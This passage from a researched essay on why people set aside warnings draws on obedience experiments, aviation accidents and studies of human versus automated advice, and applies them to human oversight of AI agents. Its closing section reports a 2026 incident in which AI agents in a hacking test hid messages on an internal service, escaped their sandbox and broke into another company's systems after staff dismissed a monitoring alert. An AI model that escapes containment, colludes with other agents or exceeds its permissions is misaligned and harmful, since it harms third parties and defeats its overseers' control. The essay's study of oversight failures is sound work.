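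Gina Perry, who searched Milgram's archive for *Behind the Shock Machine* (2012), raises the more basic possibility that many teachers did not believe the shocks were real. In Milgram's own follow-up questionnaire, 56% said they had fully believed it and another 24% thought it probable. Full belief was more common among those who had defied the experimenter (62%) than among those who had obeyed (48%), so doubt probably inflated the obedience figures. Even so, the same answers imply that more than a third of the full believers went to 450 volts. Participants also answered after the experiment, when those who had obeyed had a motive to say they had seen through the deception.

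Experiments with real shocks are another reply to Perry. In 1972, Charles Sheridan and Richard King told 26 students to shock a puppy, which they could see reacting, and 20 gave it every shock. *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* reports that only 27 of about 800 volunteers disobeyed in earlier experiments by the same researcher, which used various kinds of orders, including orders to give another person real shocks. Volunteers in a modern laboratory can reasonably assume that somebody has checked that the shocks are safe, so their compliance is easier to justify than that of Milgram's teachers.

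Another problem is that the recordings show the experimenter often going well beyond the four standard prompts, as Haslam and colleagues note. Some of Milgram's teachers were therefore responding to a prolonged argument, which is more than most people mean by a superior's word.

The explanations for obedience suggest different ways to design oversight. If people obey because they hand over responsibility, making the engineer answerable for the override should help. If they continue because they share the lead's goal, the danger is greatest in a committed team, where the lead need only mention what the customers are waiting for. Disbelief is a flaw in the experiment, but it also matters for warnings. A teacher who thought "Yale would never let anyone get hurt" was reasoning much like an engineer who thinks the lead would never delete the records unless the new copy were complete. People have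 good reason to doubt a warning that is usually false, and a superior's confidence gives them another reason.

### Doctors' orders

Hospital experiments use something closer to a warning than the actor's screams. In 1966, the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and colleagues reported a test on 22 nurses at work. A man calling himself Dr Smith, whom the nurse had never met, telephoned the ward and asked her to give a patient 20 milligrams of a drug called Astroten immediately. The label gave a maximum daily dose of 10 milligrams. Hospital rules forbade orders by telephone, and the drug was not on the ward's approved list. All but one of the nurses prepared the capsules, which were harmless, and set off to give them before an observer stopped them.

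The label was much like a soft stop, but only about half of the nurses said afterwards that they had noticed the dose exceeded the limit. The others had missed the warning, as people often miss alerts on a screen, so deference can't explain all of the 95% compliance rate. When Hofling described the situation to 12 other nurses, 10 said they would refuse, as did all 21 student nurses. Psychiatrists also underestimated obedience in Milgram's experiment, where the share of teachers who went to 450 volts was about 500 times what they had predicted. Surveys that ask people what they would do about a warning are therefore weak evidence of authority's effect.

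Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson got nearly the opposite result in 1977. They had a doctor order 18 nurses to give about three times the usual dose of Valium, and 2 of the 18 were ready to do so. These nurses knew the drug and were free to talk to colleagues or check the order. They also knew the doctor's name, which should have made them more likely to comply if it had any effect.

Because Rank and Jacobson changed several things at once, nobody can say how much each contributed. Nurses may also have become more assertive in the decade between the studies. The most likely reasons for the difference are that the nurses knew the danger and had a chance to check. Chemical-plant experiments by Manzey and colleagues also suggest this, since participants dealt with unreliable alarms far better once they could look at the plant's data. A nurse who has never heard of the drug has only the doctor's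 word and a label to go on, and can't judge the order on its merits the way a nurse who recognises an overdose can.

Neither hospital study shows how often staff give way in ordinary work. In 2003, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American non-profit that studies medication errors, surveyed about 2,000 nurses, pharmacists and others about this. Almost half (49%) said they had felt pressure to accept an order, or to dispense or give a drug, despite their concerns. About 40% of those with a concern had, at least once in the past year, assumed that the order was correct or asked a colleague to raise the matter, to avoid dealing with an intimidating prescriber. And 7% had been involved in an error in which they thought intimidation clearly played a part. The institute's surveys in 2013 and 2021 found that intimidation persisted.

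People who have been intimidated are more likely to answer a survey about it, so these percentages probably overstate how common intimidation is. They also cover doubtful orders in general, whether or not software had flagged them. But the survey does show a kind of pressure that the experiments leave out. Milgram's teachers never expected to see the experimenter again, whereas a pharmacist has to keep working with the same doctor. Many of the staff surveyed kept quiet without being told to, because they remembered an earlier conversation.

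### Smoke and fire alarms

A superior can also weaken a warning by looking unconcerned. In a 1968 experiment, Bibb Latané and John Darley had people complete questionnaires while the room gradually filled with smoke. According to the short essay *Bystander Apathy*, 75% of those who were alone reported the smoke, compared with only 10% of those sitting with two people whom the experimenters had told to ignore it.

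The researchers also tested groups of three real participants, and somebody reported the smoke in 38% of the groups. If each person had acted independently and reported it at the same rate as people who were alone, the figure would have been 98% (1 − 0.25³). Nobody had told them to stay, but each saw the other two sitting calmly. Many of those who stayed later explained the smoke away as steam or something from the air conditioning. So the others' calm had changed their estimate of the danger, as well as making it awkward to get up.

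The drop from 75% to 10% is about as large as the effect of Milgram's orders, and it took only two strangers with no authority. But only 10 people faced the passive pair, and smoke, unlike a fire alarm, is not an automated signal. *Social Influence on Evacuation Behavior in Real and Virtual Environments* (Kinateder and Warren, 2016) tested how 150 people responded to a fire alarm, each either alone or with a bystander who left or stayed put. A bystander who left made participants more likely to leave, and one who stayed made them less likely to. In virtual reality, people responded less to the alarm overall, and a bystander who stayed had a weaker effect than in a real room. This is direct evidence that a person's inaction can make others disregard an automated warning, although the bystander had no rank and gave no advice.

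One study of American student housing does consider rank. In *The Role Social Influence Has On Dormitory Residents' Responses to Fire Alarms*, Leytem (2012) asked residents how they would respond to an alarm if they were alone, or with a friend, an unknown resident or a community advisor (a student with some authority over the building). Residents thought they would be more likely to leave if they were alone, and they expected the three companions to influence them to different degrees. Most also assumed that an alarm would be false. In a later survey, *The Role of Social Influence on How Residence Hall Inhabitants Respond*, Leytem and Stark (2016) found that a quarter of residents admitted to ignoring alarms and that residents generally expected to watch what others did. The size of any effect in these answers tells us little, because residents were predicting their own behaviour, which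 Hofling's nurses did badly.

### When a person contradicts a machine

Several experiments, mostly from military research, give participants an automated aid and a human adviser who disagrees with it. In the Convoy Leader task, a participant picks a route through a hostile city. A map of past bomb attacks and enemy territory makes one route look safest, but a human adviser recommends another. The map shows a danger that a person is advising the participant to discount, although the map isn't an alarm.

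Lyons and Stokes (2011), in *Human–Human Reliance in the Context of Automation*, gave 40 people this task at three levels of risk. People followed the human less often as the risk increased. Pearson, Welk and colleagues, in *Differences in Trust between Human and Automated Decision Aids*, repeated the task with 126 students and a video of an intelligence officer. They did so partly because of a 2002 mid-air collision in which one crew had followed a controller instead of the aircraft's warning system. The students split almost evenly between the officer's route and the map's. Those who felt the situation was riskier said they trusted the officer more, but they did not choose the officer's route more often.

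The two studies' results on risk conflict, possibly because their samples differ. Lyons and Stokes's participants came from an air base and were 36 on average, while Pearson and colleagues' were students who were 19 on average. Pearson and colleagues also questioned whether the human adviser in the earlier experiment was consistent across scenarios. In both studies the officer claimed to have separate information, so a participant who followed him may simply have thought he knew more.

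*Confiance et biais d'automatisation* (Marchand, Maille and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest numbers. Its participants were 37 French student pilots and 37 experienced military aircrew. On each of 64 trials, a human controller on the ground and an AI-equipped drone supplied different pictures of a target. The participant saw a reliability rating for each and had five seconds to choose. The researchers had matched the pictures so that neither looked more plausible.

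| Which source had the higher rating | Students chose the human | Experienced aircrew chose the human |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 76% | 89% |
| Equal | 60% | 71% |
| AI | 37% | 28% |

With equal ratings, participants who ignored the source would follow the human 50% of the time. The experienced crews' 71% is clearly above that, while the students' 60% could be chance. The other rows provide a second estimate. Experienced crews followed the better-rated source 89% of the time when it was human and 72% when it was the AI, a gap of 17 points, compared with 13 points for students. So participants gave some extra weight to a source simply because it was a person, but the ratings mattered more. The controller could not give the pilot orders, and the choices were between two possible targets rather than between stopping and going on.

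People do not always favour human advice over automated advice. In *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, Merritt, Sinha and colleagues gave participants simultaneous advice on X-ray images from an automated aid and from what they believed was another person. Participants made too little use of both. According to Marchand and colleagues, the participants leaned towards the automation at first and towards the person later.

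Junior doctors must often consider both a computer's advice and a consultant's opinion, but medical research offers limited evidence on conflicts between them because most experiments test the two sources separately. In *Do as AI say*, physicians often failed to dismiss inaccurate diagnostic advice, whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a human. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* found that an AI's suggested doses significantly shifted the prescriptions of 86 intensive-care doctors, while the doses chosen by other doctors did not. Those other doctors were not present and had no authority over the participants. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants likewise identified aircraft with advice from either an AI or a human analyst.

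In *German medical students´ views regarding artificial intelligence in medicine*, 82.5% of 833 students agreed that the physician's judgement should prevail when it conflicts with a well-tested and accurate algorithm. This view about who should decide may be sound, but someone who holds it will probably find it hard to insist on an automated warning that a senior physician has dismissed.

One experiment combined an AI's advice with persuasion from a colleague. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) describes how 38 intensive-care doctors treated mannequins in a simulated ward. The researchers wrote the AI's advice, which sometimes included a dangerous dose. After the doctor had decided whether to stop the dose, a nurse tried up to three times, following a script, to change the doctor's mind. Two doctors, both junior,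 switched from stopping the unsafe dose to accepting it.

That is 5% of the doctors, but the sample is so small that the true figure could be anywhere from about 1% to 17%. The experiment also doesn't directly test a superior overriding a warning, because the nurse sided with the machine against the doctor's caution and was not the doctor's superior. Its most relevant finding may be that, before anyone pressured them, junior doctors asked for a second opinion in 70% of cases, against 28% for senior doctors. Festor and colleagues counted these requests as a safeguard because they assumed a senior doctor would reject the unsafe dose. If the senior doctor wanted to go ahead, asking would hand the decision to the person applying the pressure.

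In 2018, Robert Reeder and colleagues surveyed more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users just after each had encountered a security warning. Trust in the site was among the reasons people gave for going ahead. This shows that outside assurances can outweigh a warning, but it doesn't show what effect a manager's assurance would have, because these users were relying on a site's reputation rather than a person's instructions.

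Set side by side, the seven studies that come nearest to the question each lack at least one part of it:

| Study | Automated sign of danger | Person opposes it | Person has authority | Researchers observed behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinateder and Warren | Yes, fire alarm | Yes, by staying put | No | Yes |
| Leytem | Yes, fire alarm | Only by being present | Yes, in one scenario | No |
| Lyons and Stokes | Yes, risk map | Yes | No | Yes |
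| Pearson and colleagues | Yes, risk map | Yes | No | Yes |
| Marchand and colleagues | No, target picture | Yes | No | Yes |
| Merritt and colleagues | Partly, advice on X-rays | Yes | No | Yes |
| Festor and colleagues | No, unsafe advice | No, supports it | No | Yes |

### What carries over to automated warnings

None of the percentages above should be used directly to estimate what authority adds for an AI monitor. Milgram's orders could add 60 points because almost nobody went to 450 volts without them. Authority can add far less where people already let most dangers through, as when Anthropic's testers approved 86% of planted commands.

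One way to allow for this is to work with odds, the chance that a person overrides divided by the chance that they don't. Suppose a superior's word triples the odds, an invented figure. Then:

| Override rate without the superior | With the superior | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 15 points |
| 60% | 82% | 22 points |
| 86% | 95% | 9 points |

Nobody has shown that the multiplier stays the same across settings. But the arithmetic shows why a superior's word can do more damage to a warning system that people normally heed. In the first row, overrides more than double, and if those warnings are mostly true, the harm does too.

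Of the conditions that change compliance, a direct instruction has the strongest evidence behind it, and its effect probably carries over to automated warnings. A lead who says "Run it" should be more dangerous than one who says nothing and leaves the decision open. Silence still influences the decision, as the smoke experiment and the intimidation surveys show, particularly when staff already know what the lead wants.

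The effect of support from others probably carries over too. A colleague who also refuses, or a second person in authority who says stop, lets the engineer hold out without being the only one causing trouble. Burger's result is a reason not to count on a single peer. The disagreeing experimenters are a more promising model for oversight, because an organisation can decide in advance that somebody outside the lead's chain of command will have a say in the decision.

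Being able to check a warning should matter at least as much as it did for the Valium nurses. An engineer who can see that the new database holds 40,000 fewer records can point that out to the lead. With only a "high-risk action" label, the engineer has to weigh the automated assessment against a superior's judgment, and the convoy and pilot experiments suggest that people will then follow whichever source seems to have better information.

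The effect of distance is harder to judge. Milgram's teachers obeyed less when the experimenter instructed them by telephone, but they could cheat unobserved. A lead who sends messages from home may lose less power over the engineer, because the company's software records what the engineer did and the lead can read the log in the morning.

Distance from the victim seems likely to make people more obedient when they oversee AI. In Milgram's experiments, teachers obeyed most when someone else pressed the switch and least when they had to touch the learner. An engineer who approves a command leaves the AI agent to carry it out, and sees the customers who might lose their records only as names in a table. The engineer may also fear losing their job, a risk Milgram's volunteers did not face. The laboratory figures may therefore understate the pressure in a workplace, even where they overstate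 how firmly people believed in the danger.

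## Learning from accidents in which a person's word prevailed over an alarm

None of the experiments tested what happens when a superior contradicts an automated warning, but this happened in some accidents. Recordings and testimony from those accidents are direct evidence that people disregard such warnings under real conditions, although none of the cases involved AI. Authority can prevail over a warning when the person in charge dismisses it, when a junior person defers to a superior, or when someone has muted it beforehand. The accidents below include examples of all three.

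### Überlingen, 2002

Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which tracks nearby aircraft through their radio transponders. It first announces "traffic, traffic" to alert the crew. If the danger grows, it issues a *resolution advisory*, an instruction to climb, descend or level off. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend."

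On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev with 60 passengers and a Boeing cargo jet were converging at 36,000 feet over Überlingen in southern Germany. Five crew members sat in the Tupolev's cockpit. The pilot flying was making his second trip to Barcelona under the supervision of an instructor, who sat beside him and was in command. A co-pilot with no duties on this flight sat behind them. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the work of Germany's air accident investigators, reconstructs the last minute from the flight recorders:

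| Seconds to collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS sounds "traffic, traffic" in both cockpits. |
| 43 | The controller starts telling the Tupolev to descend quickly because of crossing traffic. The instructor orders a descent. |
| 36 | The pilot flying pushes the nose down. In the same second, TCAS sounds "climb, climb" in the Tupolev and "descend, descend" in the Boeing. |
| 33 | The co-pilot points out, "It says climb." The instructor replies, "He is guiding us down." The co-pilot asks, "Descend?" |
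| 30 | The pilot flying pulls back on the controls, and the descent stops getting steeper. |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction. He then places the other aircraft to the right, although it is on the left. |
| 27 | The pilot flying pushes forward again, and the descent steepens to more than 2,000 feet a minute. |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew report by radio that they are descending on a TCAS advisory. The controller does not hear them. |
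| 8 | TCAS sounds "increase climb" in the Tupolev. The co-pilot repeats that it says to climb, and nobody takes this up. |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people aboard. |

The instructor took the first route, since he had the authority to decide and dismissed the advisory himself. The pilot flying may have taken the second. He eased the descent six seconds after the advisory, then steepened it again after the controller repeated the order. The recorders captured his hand movements but not his reasons, so he may have been wavering or simply adjusting the controls.

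The instructor was 12 years younger than the pilot flying and had some 3,500 fewer flying hours, so his authority came from his role that night. The BFU investigators described a steep authority gradient when he decided without consulting anyone. They thought the co-pilot probably understood TCAS well and favoured climbing, but he raised the matter first as a question and then as a remark, and neither was forceful enough to make the instructor reconsider. The instructor was qualified to teach the crew training that airlines had introduced in response to earlier accidents of this kind.

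The investigators assumed that the crew would have climbed if the controller had been silent, which makes this one of the few real cases in which somebody has applied the test for authority pressure. But the controller's instruction gave the crew information as well as an order. He had a radar screen, he had evidently seen the conflict, and his instruction came seven seconds before the advisory. A crew might have trusted the same facts from someone with no power to give them orders.

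The investigators offered three possible reasons for the instructor's choice but could not decide among them. He may have trusted air traffic control highly, doubted that an advisory entitled him to depart from the controller's instructions, or not known that the other aircraft would normally receive the opposite advisory. The last reason matters most for safety, because the Tupolev was descending at the same time as the Boeing, whose crew were following their own advisory to descend.

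The controller did not know about either advisory. He was working alone at two desks while his colleague rested, a practice managers had tolerated for years. Maintenance had removed the visual conflict alert from his screen, and nobody in the control room noticed the audible one. The investigators' second-by-second chart, *Reconstruction of flightpath of B757-200 and TU154M according to radardata*, shows the Boeing's radio call next to his exchange with a third aircraft coming in to land.

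### The rule that gives the advisory precedence

The Tupolev crew's documents gave conflicting guidance. The aircraft's manual prohibited manoeuvres opposite to an advisory, but it also described air traffic control as the basic system for avoiding collisions and left the final decision on following TCAS to the captain. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a "back-up," which a pilot could read as a system for use when the controller is unavailable. The designers of TCAS intended it as a last resort that applies even when the controller is present.

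In October 2002, the investigators recommended that the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, require pilots to follow advisories regardless of what a controller says before, during or after them. ICAO adopted this principle in its procedures. A pilot must respond at once and must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction, unless following the advisory would endanger the aircraft. Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller must stop trying to change that aircraft's path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over.

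*Resolution advisories* (2025), by the Swiss aviation regulator FOCA, describes the same obligation to follow advisories immediately, even when a controller instructs otherwise. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, told FlightGlobal that only fundamentals such as the danger of hitting the ground take priority over an advisory (*Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*).

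Under the rule, crews no longer have to decide in seconds, as the Tupolev's crew did, whether the controller or the system has better information. A co-pilot who objects can point to the rule. The pilot still has the controls and can fly the other way, so the advisory is not a hard stop.

Such a strict rule suits TCAS for reasons that don't apply to many other warning systems. TCAS recalculates every second, faster than a controller's radar picture updates. It also coordinates the two aircraft, which no crew can do by judgement alone in half a minute. Obeying a false advisory usually means only a small change of height, whereas disobeying a correct one can be fatal. Someone would have to establish each of these points for a monitor that watches an AI agent before giving its flags the same precedence.

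### How often pilots follow advisories

Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, examined 12 months of radar data from the busiest part of European airspace, recorded no later than mid-2020. The data covered more than nine million flight hours and included 1,176 first advisories that lasted at least eight seconds. The researchers compared each aircraft's rate of climb or descent with what the advisory required:

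| Response to the first advisory | After 8 seconds | After 12 seconds | After 16 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed correctly | 38% | 55% | 58% |
| Too weak | 24% | 17% | 11% |
| Opposite direction | 34% | 17% | 11% |
| Stronger than required | 5% | 11% | 20% |
| Advisories assessed | 1,032 | 875 | 706 |

The 38% figure overstates how badly pilots responded. International guidance allows five seconds to react, and a level aircraft then needs about three more to reach the required rate of descent. A pilot who responded correctly could therefore narrowly fail at the eight-second mark. Many responses counted as opposite may also have been late, because a pilot told to level off may still be climbing while slowing the climb. The later columns reduce both problems, but they leave out advisories that ended sooner.

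Even so, pilots responded too weakly or in the wrong direction to about a fifth of the advisories that lasted 16 seconds. They did worst when TCAS required them to start climbing or descending. After 12 seconds, they were correctly following 21% of climb advisories and 31% of descend advisories, compared with 58% to 68% of level-off advisories. Michalski and Drozdowski also found that aircraft passed farther apart vertically when pilots complied.

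The radar data showed poor compliance at high altitude as well as near the ground. The common explanation that pilots ignore advisories near the ground because they can see the other aircraft therefore doesn't fully explain the data. Airline pilots generally complied more often than cargo, military and business pilots. Overall, pilots did not comply reliably, even though the rule is clear and they are trained to follow it. The study didn't investigate why, and it doesn't separate cases in which a controller had given a contrary instruction, so its figures can't show how much authority pressure remains.

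Some crews had no advisories to follow. In a 14-day sample of 122,068 airline flights, 696 operated for at least five minutes in a mode that gives traffic alerts without advisories, and the researchers believed most of those crews had selected it by mistake. On another 1,715 flights, TCAS was not operating. The effect is similar to that of the third route, but there is no sign that anyone senior had asked for the advisories to be turned off.

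More recent monitoring may come from airlines. The International Air Transport Association, an airline trade body, said it planned to add compliance measures to its shared flight-data service in 2025. The measures use an alternative scoring method that allows for a pilot's reaction time and the limits on how quickly an aircraft can change direction.

### Garuda Indonesia 200, 2007

The Tupolev's crew had two conflicting instructions, whereas on Garuda Indonesia flight 200 the alarms and the co-pilot agreed, and the captain went against both. *High, Hot and Fixated* (Lacagnina, 2008) recounts the Indonesian investigators' findings on the flight, which reached Yogyakarta far too high and too fast on the morning of 7 March 2007.

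The captain began a steep dive towards the runway. He told the co-pilot four times to extend the wing flaps to 15 degrees, which would have slowed the aircraft. The co-pilot did not, because the speed was above the limit for that setting, but he never told the captain why. He eventually extended the flaps to 5 degrees and said so, and the captain asked for 15 again.

The ground-proximity warning system, which alerts crews when they are flying dangerously towards the ground, produced 15 alerts and warnings during the approach. At about 150 feet it sounded "pull up." The co-pilot said, "Oh, captain. Go around, captain," meaning they should abandon the landing and climb. The captain asked whether the landing checklist was complete. The aircraft crossed the start of the runway at 232 knots, 98 knots above the proper speed. After touchdown, the co-pilot called for a go-around again. The aircraft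 ran off the far end of the runway into a rice field and burned. Of the 140 people aboard, 21 died.

The captain's case fits the first route, because his rank let him carry on after the objection. But rank may not explain why he wanted to. He told investigators that he had been "focused on landing the aircraft," and he denied that the airline's fuel-saving policy had influenced him. Lacagnina writes that the captain either did not hear the warnings or did not heed them. If he never took them in, he did not really override them.

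A later crash makes that explanation more plausible. Flight Safety Australia's *Fixation and a fatal splashdown* describes an Air Niugini crew who failed to respond to 16 audible alerts because they were fixated on completing the landing. The first officer had not recognised the danger either, so neither pilot was silencing the other. Fixation alone can apparently keep a crew from responding to a long series of alarms.

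The captain's authority better explains why the Garuda co-pilot objected but did not take control. The airline's manual required him to take over if the captain failed to respond to an unsafe approach. He was 31 and had 1,528 flying hours, while the captain was 45 and had 13,421. The co-pilot may also have lacked practice, because investigators found no record that anyone had trained him to take over.

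The written rules allowed and required the co-pilot to stop the landing. Garuda later told its pilots that it would not discipline them for going around from an unsafe approach, and reminded them of the duty to take control. The promise suggests that the airline thought fear of punishment could be a problem, although nobody has shown that such fear influenced this crew.

### Smolensk, 2010

On 10 April 2010, a Polish Air Force Tupolev taking Poland's president, Lech Kaczyński, to a memorial ceremony crashed in fog while approaching the Russian airfield of Smolensk. All 96 people aboard died, including Kaczyński and the commander of Poland's air force, General Andrzej Błasik. Before the crash, the aircraft's terrain-warning system sounded "terrain ahead" and then "pull up".

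The crew had a reason to discount the early warnings. The system's database did not include Smolensk, a military airfield, so the system could warn of terrain even during a normal descent to the runway.

The Interstate Aviation Committee, which investigates accidents across much of the former Soviet Union, conducted Russia's investigation. In its January 2011 report, the committee blamed the crew for not diverting to another airport, for descending below the safe minimum without seeing the ground, and for not responding to the terrain warnings. It also concluded that the general's presence in the cockpit and the displeasure the crew expected from the president put psychological pressure on the captain to continue. That pressure would be the second route, and it would not have required anyone to order a landing.

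A Polish state commission under the interior minister, Jerzy Miller, agreed in its July 2011 report that the crew had descended too low and reacted too late, but found no evidence that anyone had directly pressed them to land. It accepted that the importance of the flight could have put indirect pressure on the captain. It gave more weight to poor training in the air force unit, and also criticised the Russian controllers, who had told the crew the plane was on the correct path when it was not.

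The Polish commission also thought that the crew had meant to break off the approach. They tried to do so with an autopilot function that doesn't work at an airfield without an instrument landing system, and so lost several seconds. In the commission's view, the crew made a sound decision but ended up too low because they carried it out wrongly. The commission also found that someone, probably the captain, had reset an altimeter during the approach, which made it read more than 150 metres too high and quietened the terrain warnings for a time. If he did this on purpose, it was a minor example of the third route, in which the person in charge mutes the alarm.

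The evidence on pressure is limited enough to support both findings. On the cockpit recording, the crew told the Polish foreign ministry's director of diplomatic protocol that landing might be impossible, and he later said that the president had not yet decided what to do. Experts have disagreed about the general's role. A 2012 analysis for Polish prosecutors reassigned words that earlier transcripts had attributed to him, and another in 2015 attributed other remarks to him, including encouragement to continue.

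The captain might have expected disapproval for refusing to land because of an earlier flight. In August 2008, he was co-pilot when another captain refused the president's wish to land in Tbilisi during the war in Georgia. The president's allies publicly criticised that captain, although the defence minister later gave him a medal. The co-pilot could have concluded that refusing was dangerous for a career or that it was honourable, and we cannot tell from any recording which he concluded.

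### The general alarm on Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, gas from an oil well in the Gulf of Mexico reached the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon and exploded, killing 11 people. That July, Mike Williams, the rig's chief electronics technician, testified to federal investigators that the general alarm, which alerts everyone aboard, had been set not to sound automatically when detectors found fire or gas. The detectors still sent alarms to a control panel, where someone had to decide whether to sound the general alarm by hand.

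Williams said he had found this setting about a year earlier and asked about it. He was told that the rig's managers did not want false alarms waking people at three in the morning. If that is true, this is a clear example of the third route, and the motive was ordinary. Crew members who are repeatedly woken by false alarms will be tired and may respond more slowly to the next alarm.

Transocean, the rig's owner, disputed that anyone had chosen the setting for convenience. It said the setting followed accepted maritime practice and was meant to keep a minor local fault from sending the whole crew to emergency stations. Both explanations involve the same trade-off between false alarms and delay, but they differ over whether the managers had weighed it properly.

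On the night of the explosion, many gas alarms appeared on the bridge at almost the same time. The officer watching the panel sounded the general alarm only after the first explosion, and later said she had a great deal to take in. Because of the setting, the general alarm did not sound automatically, so she had to decide when to sound it during the rig's most confusing moments. An automatic alarm might have given some people time to move, but nobody can say whether it would have saved any of the 11 people who died, several of whom were already working to control the well.

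Williams also described a gas-protection system for the driller's cabin that had been bypassed for years, and said a supervisor had told him that the company ran its whole fleet that way. Once people regard a muted alarm as normal, they pay little attention to it. The US Coast Guard's 2011 report listed bypassed gas alarms and shutdown systems among the rig's safety failings.

### Stanislav Petrov, 1983

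One night in 1983 might have ended much worse if a rule had required people to act on every automated warning. Shortly after midnight on 26 September, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet bunker that received signals from early-warning satellites. The system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov phoned his superiors and told them it was a false alarm.

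He had reason to doubt the alarm because he expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, the satellite system was new, and ground radar had detected nothing. Still, by his own account, he put the chances that the alarm was real at about even. Investigators later concluded that sunlight reflecting off high clouds had misled the satellites.

Petrov disagreed with the warning because of evidence that the satellite system had not taken into account. No superior had asked him to dismiss the warning, and his instructions were to pass it on. The army later reprimanded him for failing to fill in his logbook during the alarm.

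The evidence doesn't show that Petrov single-handedly prevented a nuclear war, though popular accounts sometimes credit him with doing so. He could not order a launch, and the leaders above him might also have doubted a report of five missiles. Most of what we know about his thinking comes from interviews he gave years later. Still, a confident report of an attack would have reached those leaders at one of the tensest points of the Cold War, with only minutes to check it.

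Petrov's situation differed from that of the Tupolev's crew in two ways that affect whether the person or the alarm should prevail. Acting on a false missile warning could have been catastrophic, while acting on a false TCAS advisory changes the aircraft's altitude. Petrov also had a second source, the radar, that would confirm or refute the warning within minutes, whereas the instructor's second source was a controller who did not know what TCAS had instructed.

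### What accident cases can and cannot show

These accidents show that each route is possible. They also provide details that an override log would miss, such as the co-pilot's question at Überlingen or the reason somebody gave for a muted alarm. We can't tell from them how often authority prevails over a warning, or whether overrides do more harm than good, because we mostly learn of such cases when they end in disaster.

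In an invented example, supervisors override 1,000 warnings, of which 50 are true, and five of those 50 overrides lead to accidents. Investigators find a wrongly dismissed warning in all five cases. They do not investigate the other 995 overrides, 950 of which were correct. Someone who reads only the accident reports might conclude that people should never override a warning.

Many cases can go unnoticed when no accident follows. In the European radar data, pilots were moving opposite to 348 advisories after eight seconds, and none of those encounters ended in a collision. Near misses can also have little effect on the rules. In January 2001, two Japan Airlines jets with 677 people aboard narrowly avoided colliding after one captain followed a controller's instruction to descend against an advisory to climb. ICAO had still not changed its rules when the same conflict arose at Überlingen 17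 months later.

Petrov's case also suffers from selection bias, because he is famous for having been right. History books are unlikely to mention an officer who correctly trusted an automated warning, or who dismissed one without consequence. One celebrated override, like one disaster, is therefore weak evidence of how valuable human judgement usually is.

Motives are harder to establish than actions. The crew died at Smolensk, and two official bodies drew different conclusions about the pressure on them. The Garuda captain survived, but he had reason to describe his conduct favorably. Investigators also interpret people's actions knowing how the flight ended, so they can hear a desperate warning in a recorded remark that would have seemed casual if the plane had landed safely.

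Investigators can sometimes recommend a remedy without determining why someone acted as they did. A clear rule that the advisory takes precedence would address any of the three reasons BFU considered for the instructor's choice, especially if pilots also learned how the system coordinates the two aircraft. BFU recommended the rule three months after the collision and published its final report more than a year and a half later.

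## Learning from three recent cases in which people set aside an automated flag

Unlike those accidents, three recent cases involve AI. In 2026, OpenAI staff let a test of AI agents continue after an alert, and two weeks later agents broke into another company's systems. In 2025, OpenAI banned a ChatGPT user whose conversations its software had flagged, but it did not tell the police, and the user later killed eight people. Also in 2025, safety staff in a Maryland school district cancelled a false gun alert, but armed police still came.

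These cases are direct evidence of how organisations handle automated flags, but like the accidents, they became public only because something went wrong. Authority is also just one possible explanation for each outcome. The people involved may have had too many flags to deal with or followed a policy that turned out badly, or a message may not have reached the person who needed it.

### OpenAI's alert of 27 June 2026

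In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. In its test, ExploitGym, a model has to find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran the models as agents in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment with no direct connection to the internet. It also turned off some of the safeguards its products have, so that it could see the models' full abilities.

Agents in this test and in other research runs misused an internal service that was there to supply them with software packages. They left each other messages on it and exploited flaws in it to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In August, OpenAI published a technical report that lists several earlier signs of trouble:

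| Date in 2026 | Sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission. | The report mentions none. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert about agents scanning the internal network. | Responders investigated. On-call staff advised that the run need not stop. |
| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of the package service. | Responders found that agents had taken control of the service, and rebuilt it. Tests resumed on 7 July. |
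| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a security incident. | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer concerned about its own data. |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual account activity. | OpenAI investigated, stopped the tests and found evidence on 20 July that its own agents were involved. |

The alert on 27 June was correct, since agents had gained administrator control of the package service the day before. The responders traced the scanning to agents in an ExploitGym run and found that these agents were using the service as a message board and to move through the network. The on-call staff therefore knew a good deal when they advised that the run could continue.

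OpenAI's report has only one sentence about this advice. It doesn't give the staff's reasons or identify who made the final decision, and it mentions no deadline or instruction from a superior. So the report documents a judgement by on-call staff but no pressure from above. Competition with other AI companies might have made staff reluctant to stop a test even if nobody told them to continue, but the report contains no evidence for or against this.

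OpenAI's account doesn't mention pressure, but that is weak evidence that there was none. OpenAI wrote the account itself, and in the same week Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed the company over the incident, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI also asked METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, for an independent analysis. However, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that it asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Their analysis therefore doesn't check the June decision.

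The alert may have looked normal for a hacking test. Staff who have told agents to attack software will expect alerts about attacks, most of which will need no action. But these agents were attacking OpenAI's own shared service, which was not part of their task. The responders had found that out, so if they did think the alert was normal, they misjudged how serious the activity was.

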